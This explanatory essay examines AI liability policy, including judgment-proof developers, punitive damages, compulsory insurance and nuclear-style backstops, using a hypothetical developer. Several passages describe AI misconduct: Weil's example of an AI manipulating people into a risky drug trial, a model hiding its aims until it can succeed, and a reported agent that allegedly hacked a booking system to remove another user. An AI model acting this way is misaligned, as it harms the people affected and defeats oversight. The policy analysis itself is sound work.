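If Larkfield skips the assessment, it has a 1% chance of losing its $4bn, an average cost of $40m. Under strict liability, the assessment would cut that chance to 0.4% and the average cost to $16m, saving $24m. Under negligence, the assessment would save the full $40m if a developer that does it escapes liability. Both savings are less than the assessment's $50m cost, so Larkfield skips it under either rule.

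The savings grow with Larkfield's assets:

| Larkfield's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $4bn | $24m | $40m |
| $5bn | $30m | $50m |
| $8.3bn | $50m | $83m |
| $20bn | $120m | $200m |

Larkfield would do the assessment if it had more than $5bn in assets under a negligence rule, or more than about $8.3bn under strict liability. The threshold is higher under strict liability because Larkfield would still have a 0.4% chance of losing everything after paying for the assessment.

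The negligence threshold depends on courts working well. If victims had only an even chance of proving their case against a careless Larkfield, the threshold would double to $10bn, and strict liability would be the stronger incentive.

The strict liability threshold assumes that Larkfield must choose between a full assessment and none. It could also run the hurried $15m version, which prevents half as much expected harm. Under strict liability, Larkfield would run the hurried version once it had $5bn, but would not run the full one until it had about $11.7bn. Under negligence, a hurried assessment is careless and gives no protection, so Larkfield would run the full one once it had $5bn.

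If Larkfield has $4bn, however, no rule that makes it pay only after an attack can get it to spend the $50m on an assessment. Such a rule can take at most the whole $4bn, and a 1% chance of losing that costs Larkfield $40m on average. Even if a legislature reversed the burden of proof, removed a cap on damages or doubled the award, Larkfield would still save at least $10m on average by skipping the assessment. It would have a financial reason to do the assessment only if the assessment were cheaper, Larkfield had more money, or it faced a cost even without an attack, such as a penalty for skipping.

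### Worse disasters and unwise releases

A company has no financial reason to limit the damage if it would go bankrupt either way. Suppose Larkfield could spend $10m on a system that detects attacks early and cuts the harm from $20bn to $10bn. At a 1% chance of an attack, the system would prevent $100m of expected harm, but it would save Larkfield nothing because either amount would bankrupt it.

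Shavell's model also covers the decision whether to engage in a risky activity at all. His example is an electricity company with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Larkfield's equivalent decision is whether to release its AI model. Releasing it after an assessment costs society $130m on average: $50m for the assessment and $80m in remaining expected harm. If the release would bring only $60m in benefits, all of it Larkfield's profit, Larkfield should not release the model. But releasing it without the assessment costs Larkfield only $40m on average, less than its profit, so it releases the model anyway.

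Requiring Larkfield to do the assessment would raise its average cost under strict liability to $66m, which would stop this release. Larkfield would still release a model that brought in $70m. Shavell noted that safety regulation makes a company pay for the required precautions but not for the harm that remains.

### Can a poor company be too careful?

Some economists dispute Shavell's prediction that judgment-proof companies take too little care. He treated care as effort that leaves a company's assets intact. If care costs money, spending on it reduces what victims can collect, so the company would have lost part of that money after an accident anyway. *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation* (Mason and Swanson, 1996) reports that Beard and Posey each used this effect to argue that such companies may take too much care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* likewise shows that when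 care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than a negligence rule does.

The effect matters when an accident is likely. If a company has an even chance of going bankrupt, then half the time it pays for its precautions with money it would have lost anyway. The effect almost disappears for rare disasters. Allowing for it lowers Larkfield's strict liability threshold from $8.33bn to $8.30bn and leaves the negligence threshold at $5bn.

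### Evidence from chemicals, oil and hospitals

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and its emissions occasionally stopped nearby traffic. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8m but never collected the money, because the company was worth $32.

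*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) retells this story and asks how common such arrangements are. Alberini and Austin studied chemical spills in American states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison between states is misleading. After allowing for this, they found that strict liability made spills less severe. They also found signs that companies had moved their riskier work to smaller firms with less to lose.

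Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, had already looked for this pattern across the US economy. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, where the damages are huge but the disease appears years later, leaving a company plenty of time to put its assets out of reach. They found that the number of small companies started between 1967 and 1980 grew noticeably faster in hazardous industries than overall trends would suggest. They attribute this to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

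Hansmann and Kraakman note in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that the study did not separate subsidiaries, which are companies owned by other companies, from independent firms. It therefore cannot show how often large companies were hiding their own hazards in subsidiaries.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) offers a more convincing test. When a subsidiary can't afford to clean up its pollution, the government may try to make the parent company pay. American appeals courts disagreed about when it could do so until the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Bestfoods* in 1998. The Court held that a parent is liable only if it operated the polluting site itself or abused the corporate form. The ruling gave parents new protection in some parts of the country but changed little where courts already used a narrow rule.

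Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas, including plants with the same parent company. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, but did not detectably increase production or hiring. The increase in releases was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's model would predict. It may have been modest partly because another federal law still regulated waste at working plants.

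The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a larger figure of 39% more toxic emissions for each added layer of corporate hierarchy. This figure is less reliable because it is only an association, and companies with dirtier operations may choose to have more layers.

Texas made it harder for companies to escape liability through bankruptcy. According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 law required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets, at premiums that reflected their safety records. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small companies' environmental outcomes improved substantially and that they produced less. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive drilling,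 which may have been doing more harm than good, stopped altogether.

Oil companies can also pass on a liability by selling an old well before it has to be sealed. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-earning wells are especially likely to pass to low-earning companies. The new owners get about as much out of the wells but are less likely to seal them.

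Medicine offers a test of how safety changes when the law limits what defendants pay, even if they have more. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied five American states that introduced caps on malpractice damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Patient safety in those states' hospitals gradually worsened relative to hospitals in other states.

In all of these studies, people took less care when they had less to lose. But the studies mostly cover harms that happen often enough for researchers to count, such as spills and hospital errors, and the same comparison is impossible for a disaster that has never happened.

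### How much AI developers could pay

The leading AI developers are much larger than a Texas driller. Ramakrishnan lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and notes that several of them work closely with cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. He also cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that put big American technology companies' AI spending for the year above $700bn. The richest of these companies could survive a $20bn judgment, so under Shavell's model they have good reason to take a Larkfield-sized attack seriously.

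A developer's spending is a poor measure of what victims could collect from it. The chips it buys this year will be worth much less by the time a court awards damages. An independent developer's market value depends largely on expected profits, which a catastrophe caused by its model could wipe out before any trial.

Debt further reduces the amount victims can collect. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that in an American bankruptcy, lenders who hold specific assets as security are paid before people the company has injured. Suppose Larkfield borrowed $2bn against its data centres and paid the money to its shareholders. Victims could then collect only $2bn. Under strict liability, the assessment would save Larkfield $12m instead of $24m.

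A technology group could put its riskiest models in a separate company with little capital, and a court would not ordinarily make the group pay that company's debts. Victims could still sue the group for its own carelessness if the group's own staff had made the dangerous decisions. This arrangement is harder with a frontier model than with a pesticide, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model is unlikely to have almost no assets. But a tiny company can take a model whose weights somebody else has published, remove its safeguards and sell access to it.

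Owners can also escape liability when harm is delayed. In a strategy Mason and Swanson call looting, shareholders take their profits and close the company before the harm appears. State laws commonly let claimants pursue former shareholders for only three to five years after a company dissolves, and then only for what they received. Attackers could use a model's stolen weights after that period ends. Looting is a greater risk with a failing AI developer, because a thriving one has too much to lose by closing.

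Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, warns that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment against even a wealthy developer if it is foreign and has few assets in their country. Strict rules in one country could also push development abroad. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. A $5bn minimum would be enough to make Larkfield do the assessment under a negligence rule, if courts worked perfectly. The minimum would have to be $20bn to cover all the harm from the attack. Shavell objects that such a rule shuts out companies that could easily pay for the average harm they cause. Larkfield could afford the $80m of expected harm that remains after an assessment, but a $20bn minimum would still exclude it. The rule would also leave frontier AI to the few largest companies.

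Hansmann and Kraakman would make shareholders pay what the company cannot, in proportion to their holdings. After an attack on Larkfield, someone who owned 1% of the company would owe $160m of the missing $16bn. Before buying shares, large investors would therefore want to know whether Larkfield had tested its model. But Hansmann and Kraakman concede that we can't tell from the available evidence whether the rule would be better overall, and shareholders would look for ways around it, as companies do now.

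### Limits that wealth does not remove

Some harms exceed any company's assets. If a model contributed to a million deaths and a court valued each at only $1m, the award would be $1tn. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe might still leave no working courts. Governments that develop or use AI pose a different problem, because they can often shield themselves from lawsuits and their officials tend to worry more about politics than damages.

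The people running a company may have little to lose even when the company has a lot at stake. Akey and Appel found that the extra pollution came mainly from companies whose executives earned more when the share price became more volatile. An executive with share options gains a lot if the price soars but loses only the options if it collapses. An executive who expects to leave in three years may also care little about a lawsuit that will take six. Shavell suggested that the threat of prison might deter people who are not deterred by the company's losses, though criminal punishment is costly for society.

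Competition can also outweigh liability. Larkfield's $50m cost includes the ordinary profit it would lose by waiting, but waiting could cost far more in a race to dominate a new market. Suppose the delay lowered its chance of winning a $50bn market by one percentage point. That would cost it another $500m on average. Even if Larkfield had unlimited assets, the assessment would save it only $120m under strict liability or $200m under negligence, so Larkfield would skip it. Society would lose much less than $500m from the delay, because a rival would probably win the market instead.

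Liability also doesn't account for many of the effects one developer has on others. If Larkfield invents a better safety test, its rivals can use it and their customers benefit, but Larkfield's legal bills fall only to the extent that the test makes its own models safer. If Larkfield publishes technical details that help competitors catch up, other companies may rush their releases. Weil doubts that anyone could successfully sue Larkfield over any resulting accidents.

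Finally, a real developer would have to guess how likely an attack is. If Larkfield could pay in full but its managers thought the chance was 0.4%, they would expect the assessment to save $48m under strict liability and would reasonably skip it. Under negligence, they would skip it if they thought the chance was below 0.25%. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to check their estimate against, and two competent experts might easily disagree by a factor of ten.

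Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that liability often works badly for catastrophic risks because such risks are rare and extreme, but they criticize regulation for the same reason. A regulator would not know the probability of a catastrophe either, but it could still order Larkfield to run the tests.

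## Punitive damages, compulsory insurance and government backstops

An AI disaster could cause more damage than any developer could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes that when a model causes a smaller harm that its developer can still afford to pay for, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took.

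Weil gives the example of an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates some into taking part, and they suffer terrible side effects. Nobody told the system to do this. A more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. Under Weil's proposal, the injured people would therefore receive compensation for their injuries, plus punitive damages based on that possible disaster.

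### How large the award would be

Suppose Larkfield's next model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that costs $50tn. (Oxford Law Blogs (2025) quotes an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16tn.) The expected harm is $500m, but Larkfield could never pay for the pandemic. There is also a 5% chance that the same fault causes a near miss, injuring a few people and doing $20m of damage. For Larkfield to bear the $500m on average, courts would have to award $10bn in punitive damages for each near miss.

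Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one claimant's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the claimant's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to pay for, here $500m.
- CP is the claimant's compensatory damages. If one claimant suffered all the damage, this is $20m.
- CT is the total payable harm to expect from the model, here 5% of $20m, or $1m.
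- EP measures how far preventing this kind of injury would also prevent the disaster. If precautions that halve the expected injuries also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of disaster by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the payable injuries.

With only one kind of injury, EP and EA are equal and the formula gives $500m × 20, or $10bn. With several kinds, the formula assigns most of the punitive damages to the injuries most closely connected to the disaster.

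N is the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the model. Evaluators could list the ways the model might cause a disaster, then estimate how likely the model is to be capable of each and how likely it would be to use that capability. The total would be a minimum, because it leaves out anything the evaluators failed to imagine.

Weil thinks CT is fairly easy to estimate, because a dangerous model will probably be off the market by the time of the trial and the court can add up the harm it actually did. But using the actual harm makes the award far too small. CT would be $20m instead of $1m, which would cut the award from $10bn to $500m. Larkfield has only a 5% chance of having to pay, so its expected cost would be $25m. The court also has to estimate how likely a near miss was in the first place.

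A required assessment would supply some of the evidence for these estimates. A developer that skipped it would have no pre-release estimate of its own. A legislature could therefore tell courts to accept any reasonable estimate from the claimant unless the developer had an assessment to offer in response.

### Limits on punitive damages

American courts ordinarily award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, not for ordinary carelessness. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says this requirement should be removed, but that courts are unlikely to remove it without legislation. Existing law might already allow punitive damages when a developer skips a required assessment. Managers who know the law requires a test for catastrophic misuse and release the model without it have arguably disregarded the danger on purpose.

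The US Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer refused to settle claims against a driver after a fatal crash, which left him facing a judgment well above his policy limit. Utah's highest court approved $145m in punitive damages on top of $1m in compensation. The US Supreme Court rejected the award and said that few awards would be constitutional if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation exceeded single digits. It left some room for higher ratios when especially bad conduct causes only a small financial loss.

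A $10bn punitive award for Larkfield's near miss would be 500 times the $20m in compensatory damages. Under a nine-to-one limit, a court could add at most $180m, and Larkfield would expect to pay $9m in punitive damages for a risk worth $500m. The $10bn award would stay within the limit only if the near miss had caused more than $1.1bn of damage.

One precedent that helps Weil is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10m in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, though it may consider the danger to them when judging how bad the conduct was. Almost everyone at risk from a $50tn pandemic would be outside the lawsuit. Weil argues that a statute could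 warn developers in advance and so meet part of the constitutional concern about fair notice. That may be right, but a warning would not obviously answer the objection to punishing developers for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

### Disasters without near misses

The proposal relies on near misses being much more common than disasters. In the Larkfield example there are 5,000 near misses for every disaster, so an award of $10bn for each near miss covers a $50tn harm. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $5tn, which nobody could pay. Weil accepts that punitive damages would not work for disasters that are unlikely to give any warning. An obvious candidate is a disaster caused by a model that hides its aims until it can succeed, which is also one of the cases that worry people most.

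The threat can work even if no near misses happen, as long as managers expect them and take precautions. It does not deter managers who expect none.

Larkfield might also suppress near misses, by training its model out of the small, visible misbehaviour that leads to lawsuits, without reducing the larger danger. Weil shares this worry, and the formula partly addresses it. If Larkfield halved the chance of a near miss to 2.5% without changing the risk of a pandemic, CT would halve, the award would double to $20bn and the expected cost would still be $500m. This works only if the court knows that near misses have become rarer, and Larkfield would pay nothing if it eliminated them completely.

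Larkfield's limited assets also weaken its incentive to do the assessment. Suppose the assessment would cut the chance of the pandemic by 60% and leave the chance of a near miss unchanged. The correct award would fall from $10bn to $4bn, which would save a rich developer $300m on average. Larkfield has only $4bn, so a near miss would ruin it with or without the assessment, and the assessment would save it nothing. Insurance could solve this, but California and New York generally don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so their legislatures would have to make an exception.

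### Can juries estimate the risk?

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that courts' estimates would be ad hoc, vary widely and miss much of the available information. Developers would get such unreliable guidance about which precautions to take that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers.

In the AXRP interview, Weil says that juries don't need to be accurate. Each side would call experts, and as long as juries were not biased in one direction, developers would still expect to pay roughly the right amount on average. Weil adds that writing safety rules requires even more knowledge, because a regulator has to know what to do about a risk as well as how large it is. This is a good argument against rules that prescribe a safe design, but a weaker one against a rule that only requires a developer to run tests.

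The argument about averages also assumes that the developer can pay the high awards. Suppose the correct award is $4bn and juries are equally likely to award $1bn or $7bn. A rich company would pay $4bn on average, but Larkfield would pay $2.5bn, because it could pay only $4bn of a $7bn award.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a fixed formula instead, under which damages would rise with the number of listed danger signs the system had shown. This would leave juries less discretion. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary and that some of the signs, such as self-improvement, can't be marked simply as present or absent. A legislature could still choose a rougher formula than Weil's if doing so made awards more predictable.

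### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, and the developer would start paying premiums before anyone was hurt. But insurers have to be willing to sell it.

Insurers can cover thousands of drivers because most car accidents are unrelated, so the total for a year is fairly predictable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on Baruch Berliner's 1982 criteria for whether a risk is insurable. They include whether losses happen by chance, how large the worst loss could be, how well an insurer can estimate the average loss, how much more the customer knows than the insurer, and whether the premium is affordable. Larkfield does badly on most of these. One flaw can injure many people at once, there is no useful history of claims, and Larkfield knows far more about its model than an insurer does. A good assessment would help an insurer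 estimate losses and understand the model, but the worst loss would still be huge.

No sharp line separates insurable from uninsurable risks, because insurability depends largely on how much risk insurers are willing to take on. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that the largest single policies are in the low billions of dollars and that no company seems to have more than about $20bn of cover in total. In the interview, Weil puts the usual maximum nearer $10bn.

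Few of the policies that AI developers held in 2025 mentioned AI. Brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations. A technology company's professional liability policy might cover faulty code, and its general liability policy might cover an injury caused by a product containing an AI agent. Insurers use the term "silent AI" for AI cover that they never meant to sell, and some have started to exclude it. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

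Larkfield's victims could expect little from these policies even without the new exclusions. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for each underlying error, so if one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, a policy with a $5m limit per claim pays $5m in total.

### Making insurance compulsory

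Suppose Larkfield is strictly liable and has to buy $10bn of cover for the cyberattack risk, at a premium equal to what the insurer expects to pay out. The premium would be $100m without the assessment and $40m with it. The assessment costs $50m and would save $60m in premiums, so Larkfield would do it. It would do so even if its managers thought an attack was impossible, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

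However, the premium has to depend on whether Larkfield does the assessment. If Larkfield paid the same amount either way and the insurance covered all of its liability, the assessment would save it nothing. It would have even less reason to test than it does without insurance, when it could lose its own $4bn. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for the harm.

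Real premiums might far exceed expected losses. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might cover a frontier developer for a few hundred million dollars, with premiums of 6–10% of the amount covered, and that the market would probably fail for cover much above $500m. At 6%, Larkfield's $10bn of cover would cost $600m. If most of that reflected the insurer's general uncertainty about AI, the premium would discourage Larkfield from releasing models but give it little extra reason to test them.

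Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, also warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. This risk seems more serious for a developer's customers, who pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices, than for strangers injured in a cyberattack.

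### When an insurer polices safety

An insurer can reduce moral hazard by inspecting its customers, refusing to cover dangerous ones, charging them more or leaving them to pay part of each loss. Trout's 2025 paper asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.)

Insurers pay more attention to a few large policies than to many small ones. Specialist insurers tend to do better at preventing harm, especially mutuals, which their customers own. An insurer with no competitors also gains more from safety research, because no rival can use the results to win its customers. Clear, strict liability also helps, since an insurer can often reduce claims more cheaply by hiring lawyers or keeping damaging facts off paper than by preventing harm. Under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry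 might prefer safety standards to stay low, because courts compare a developer's conduct with common practice.

Nuclear insurance is Trout's best example. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. A 1981 study used premiums to calculate that insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The official estimate at the time was one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate than the official one.

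Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included it in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost them $32.5bn. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they recognise, even with little data, but not one they have never considered. Governments had not foreseen the attacks either. Cyber insurance has been profitable overall, but Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that its record shows how hard it would be to price the risk of an individual AI company. Even if insurers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they can still refuse to cover a developer that has skipped its assessment.

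Trout would therefore require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2bn of cover from a highly rated insurer, without the usual exclusions. Developers could not use a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the business that owns it, because a rich technology group could then satisfy the law by moving money between its own companies. Since no insurer might be willing to provide the cover, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't.

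By contrast, Trout thinks that requiring many AI companies to carry about $100m of cover, with exclusions allowed, would do little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and wait for data on smaller losses.

### The nuclear scheme

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities were unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The owner of a reactor has to pay for all the nuclear damage that courts award to the public, up to a limit, and after a severe release of radiation it loses most of its legal defences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the money for one accident at a large reactor would come from these layers:

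| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | The private insurer of the site | $500m |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, about $158m per reactor | $15bn |
| Surcharge | The same owners, about $7.9m per reactor | $750m |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set amount |

The first three layers total about $16.3bn. The first is cheap, with an average annual premium of about $1.1m for a single-reactor site. Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident uses up the first. They then pay at most $24.7m per reactor each year, so victims could wait more than six years for all of the money.

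The second layer gives each owner a reason to care about the safety of other owners' reactors. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the industry's own inspection body took ignored warnings to a utility's board and the government regulator, which led to the dismissal of two senior executives.

Oxford Law Blogs describes a similar proposal for AI, in which frontier developers would be jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could pay. If Larkfield had four rivals, they would owe the $16bn that Larkfield couldn't pay. Larkfield's assessment would save them $96m on average, so they would have good reason to insist on it, or even to pay the $50m for it themselves.

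*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the government as the third payer in the nuclear scheme and credits the arrangement with drawing private insurers into the market. But the government's promise is vague. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress would have to approve any payment above the limit, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

No claim has reached the upper layers of coverage. The largest American case, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, led to payments of about $71m. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90bn of damage to the public. The American liability limit for three reactors at one site would be about $48bn. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents.

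### Trout's version for AI

In the same 2024 paper, Trout proposes that frontier developers should be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be capped. Victims could sue only the developer, so insurers could put all their capacity behind one policy instead of spreading it among the developer, its cloud provider and its business customers.

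Under exclusive liability, a hospital that connected an AI agent to its equipment without basic precautions would owe nothing for a resulting catastrophe, even though it could have prevented it cheaply. Trout expects users to have less control as models become more autonomous, which makes this drawback less serious for agents than for a model that a criminal directs step by step.

Weil thinks the nuclear model is wrong for AI. A liability cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but Weil's main aim is to prevent the disaster. Regulators can also pair a nuclear cap with good safety rules because engineers know how to make a plant safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to do that for the most powerful AI.

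### The state as last insurer

Trout's other 2024 paper proposes a compulsory government programme for harms that no private insurer could cover. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the government would take on the liability. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee would not depend on a near miss or a lawsuit. Insurance against human extinction would be meaningless, so for that risk the fee would act as a tax.

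The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, and paying them for honest answers. The method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. If 30% of experts chose a risk estimate that the group had expected only 15% to choose, those 30% would earn a bonus. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee.

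Even honest experts can be wrong about the 1-in-100,000 risk. If their estimates range from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, a fair fee for Larkfield could be anywhere from $50m to $5bn. Weil makes a related objection to taxing AI, arguing that if officials could measure a model's risk accurately before release, they could simply decide whether to allow the release.

The fee might also fail to reward testing. Trout criticises the fees that the US government once charged nuclear plants for its protection, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power and gave owners no reason to operate more safely. But Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. Unless the fee also depended on the risk assessment, Larkfield would pay the same whether or not it did one.

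Governments have good reason to settle their role in advance. Trout points out that no government can credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster, so it already bears much of the risk without being paid for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that a government that commits beforehand can ask for something in return, such as security measures or transparency. It could also ask for a completed risk assessment.

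### Do caps weaken care?

A liability cap combined with compulsory insurance can increase what a developer stands to lose. Without insurance, Larkfield can lose only $4bn. If the law capped its liability at $10bn and made it insure the whole amount, its premium would reflect $10bn of possible harm. A $5bn cap would be too low, because the assessment would reduce the premium by only $30m and Larkfield would skip it.

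Trout argues that raising a cap far above $200bn would make developers scale back their activities rather than take more care. This is plausible for precautions that prevent an attack, but a cap also affects precautions that limit the damage. The early detection system that would halve the harm from an attack would save Larkfield nothing if Larkfield's liability were capped at $10bn. A legislature could require such systems or make the developer pay a share of the losses above the cap.

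### Should the insurance lapse if the developer skips the assessment?

Cancelling the insurance as a punishment would mostly hurt the victims, and it might not even deter Larkfield. Suppose Larkfield's liability is capped at the $10bn of cover, and it gets the $40m premium by promising to do the assessment. Keeping the promise costs $90m in total. If Larkfield breaks the promise and the insurer cancels the policy after an attack, Larkfield pays the $40m premium and has a 1% chance of losing its $4bn, for an average cost of $80m. Breaking the promise therefore saves it $10m on average, and after an attack its victims receive $4bn instead of $10bn.

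A better rule would make the insurer pay the victims and then let it recover what it can from Larkfield. British law often requires car insurers to pay an injured stranger even if the driver broke the terms of the policy, and lets them claim the money back afterwards. Larkfield would still save $10m by cheating, but the insurer would lose $6bn after an attack, so it would have a strong reason to check that Larkfield had done the assessment. If the insurer had to see the completed assessment before giving the discount, skipping it would cost Larkfield the full $100m premium, $10m more than complying.

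The Price-Anderson Act has a similar arrangement for the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The government covers their liability for an accident, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and employees who break the rules knowingly can face criminal penalties.

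## Liability instead of supervision, or alongside it

Supervision, which includes fining companies for breaking safety rules, can operate alongside liability, as it has for American nuclear operators for decades. For AI, the Trump administration would rather rely mainly on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

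Economists studied the choice between liability and regulation long before frontier AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four tests for making it: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm they do, whether they might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

### Shavell's four tests

Liability works best when companies know more than officials, because a company that expects to pay for its accidents can choose its own precautions. AI developers usually do know more about their models. Their greater knowledge favours strict liability over negligence, since a court applying negligence has to work out what a careful developer would have done. But a developer that skipped its risk assessment also knows little about its model's dangers, and a regulator needs little expertise to order the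 assessment. Governments also know some things that developers don't, such as classified details of how weapons work.

The second test favours supervision whenever the harm could exceed a company's assets, as it does for Larkfield.

The third test is whether victims will sue. They may not know what hurt them, or each may have lost too little to bother. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a user in Australia asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Few people would hire a lawyer over a lost place in a fitness class. Suppose Larkfield were strictly liable and could pay in full. The assessment would then be worth its $50m cost only if the chance of a lawsuit was at least 42%.

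Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects AI harms to be more concentrated than climate harms and easier to trace to one system and its developer. Weil would tax carbon instead of relying on lawsuits because nobody can link a particular flood to a particular ton of carbon dioxide. Weil's expectation about AI seems right for a $20bn attack, but much less so for a model that gives millions of people slightly bad advice.

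The fourth test usually favours liability, because courts spend money on a case only after somebody has been hurt, while a regulator has to check every company, including the safe ones. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the difference is small. If a regulator spent $5m checking Larkfield's assessment, society would still come out $65m ahead. If an attack would lead to $2bn in legal fees and had a 1% chance of happening, the expected legal fees would be $20m. The harm done by bad rules is a bigger drawback of supervision than its expense. Weil says that nuclear regulation has almost entirely stifled the American nuclear industry.

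The first test favours liability, the second favours supervision, and the other two depend on the kind of harm and the quality of the regulator. Shavell gave no formula for weighing the four tests. But an earlier version of the paper (1983) concluded that the government should constrain activities directly when they involve significant hazards to health or the environment, and a model that could help someone attack power stations would seem to pose such a hazard.

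### What each adds to the other

Shavell also modelled the two together in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because companies may not be sued or may be unable to pay. Neither is always better, and using both is generally best.

Suppose another developer has a model with only a 0.1% chance of leading to a $20bn attack, so the same $50m assessment would prevent just $12m of expected harm. A regulator that can't tell the two developers apart has to order the assessment from both or from neither. Ordering it from both yields a net gain of $70m at Larkfield and a net loss of $38m at the other developer.

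Liability's weakness is that Larkfield has only $4bn to lose. Under strict liability, the assessment saves it $24m and costs $50m, leaving a gap of $26m. A penalty for skipping can fill that gap, because Larkfield would have to pay it even if no attack ever happened. The size of the penalty needed depends on the liability rule behind it:

| Liability rule | What Larkfield saves by assessing | Expected penalty needed |
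|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $50m |
| Negligence, if victims of a careless Larkfield win half the time | $20m | $30m |
| Strict liability | $24m | $26m |
| Negligence, if victims of a careless Larkfield always win | $40m | $10m |

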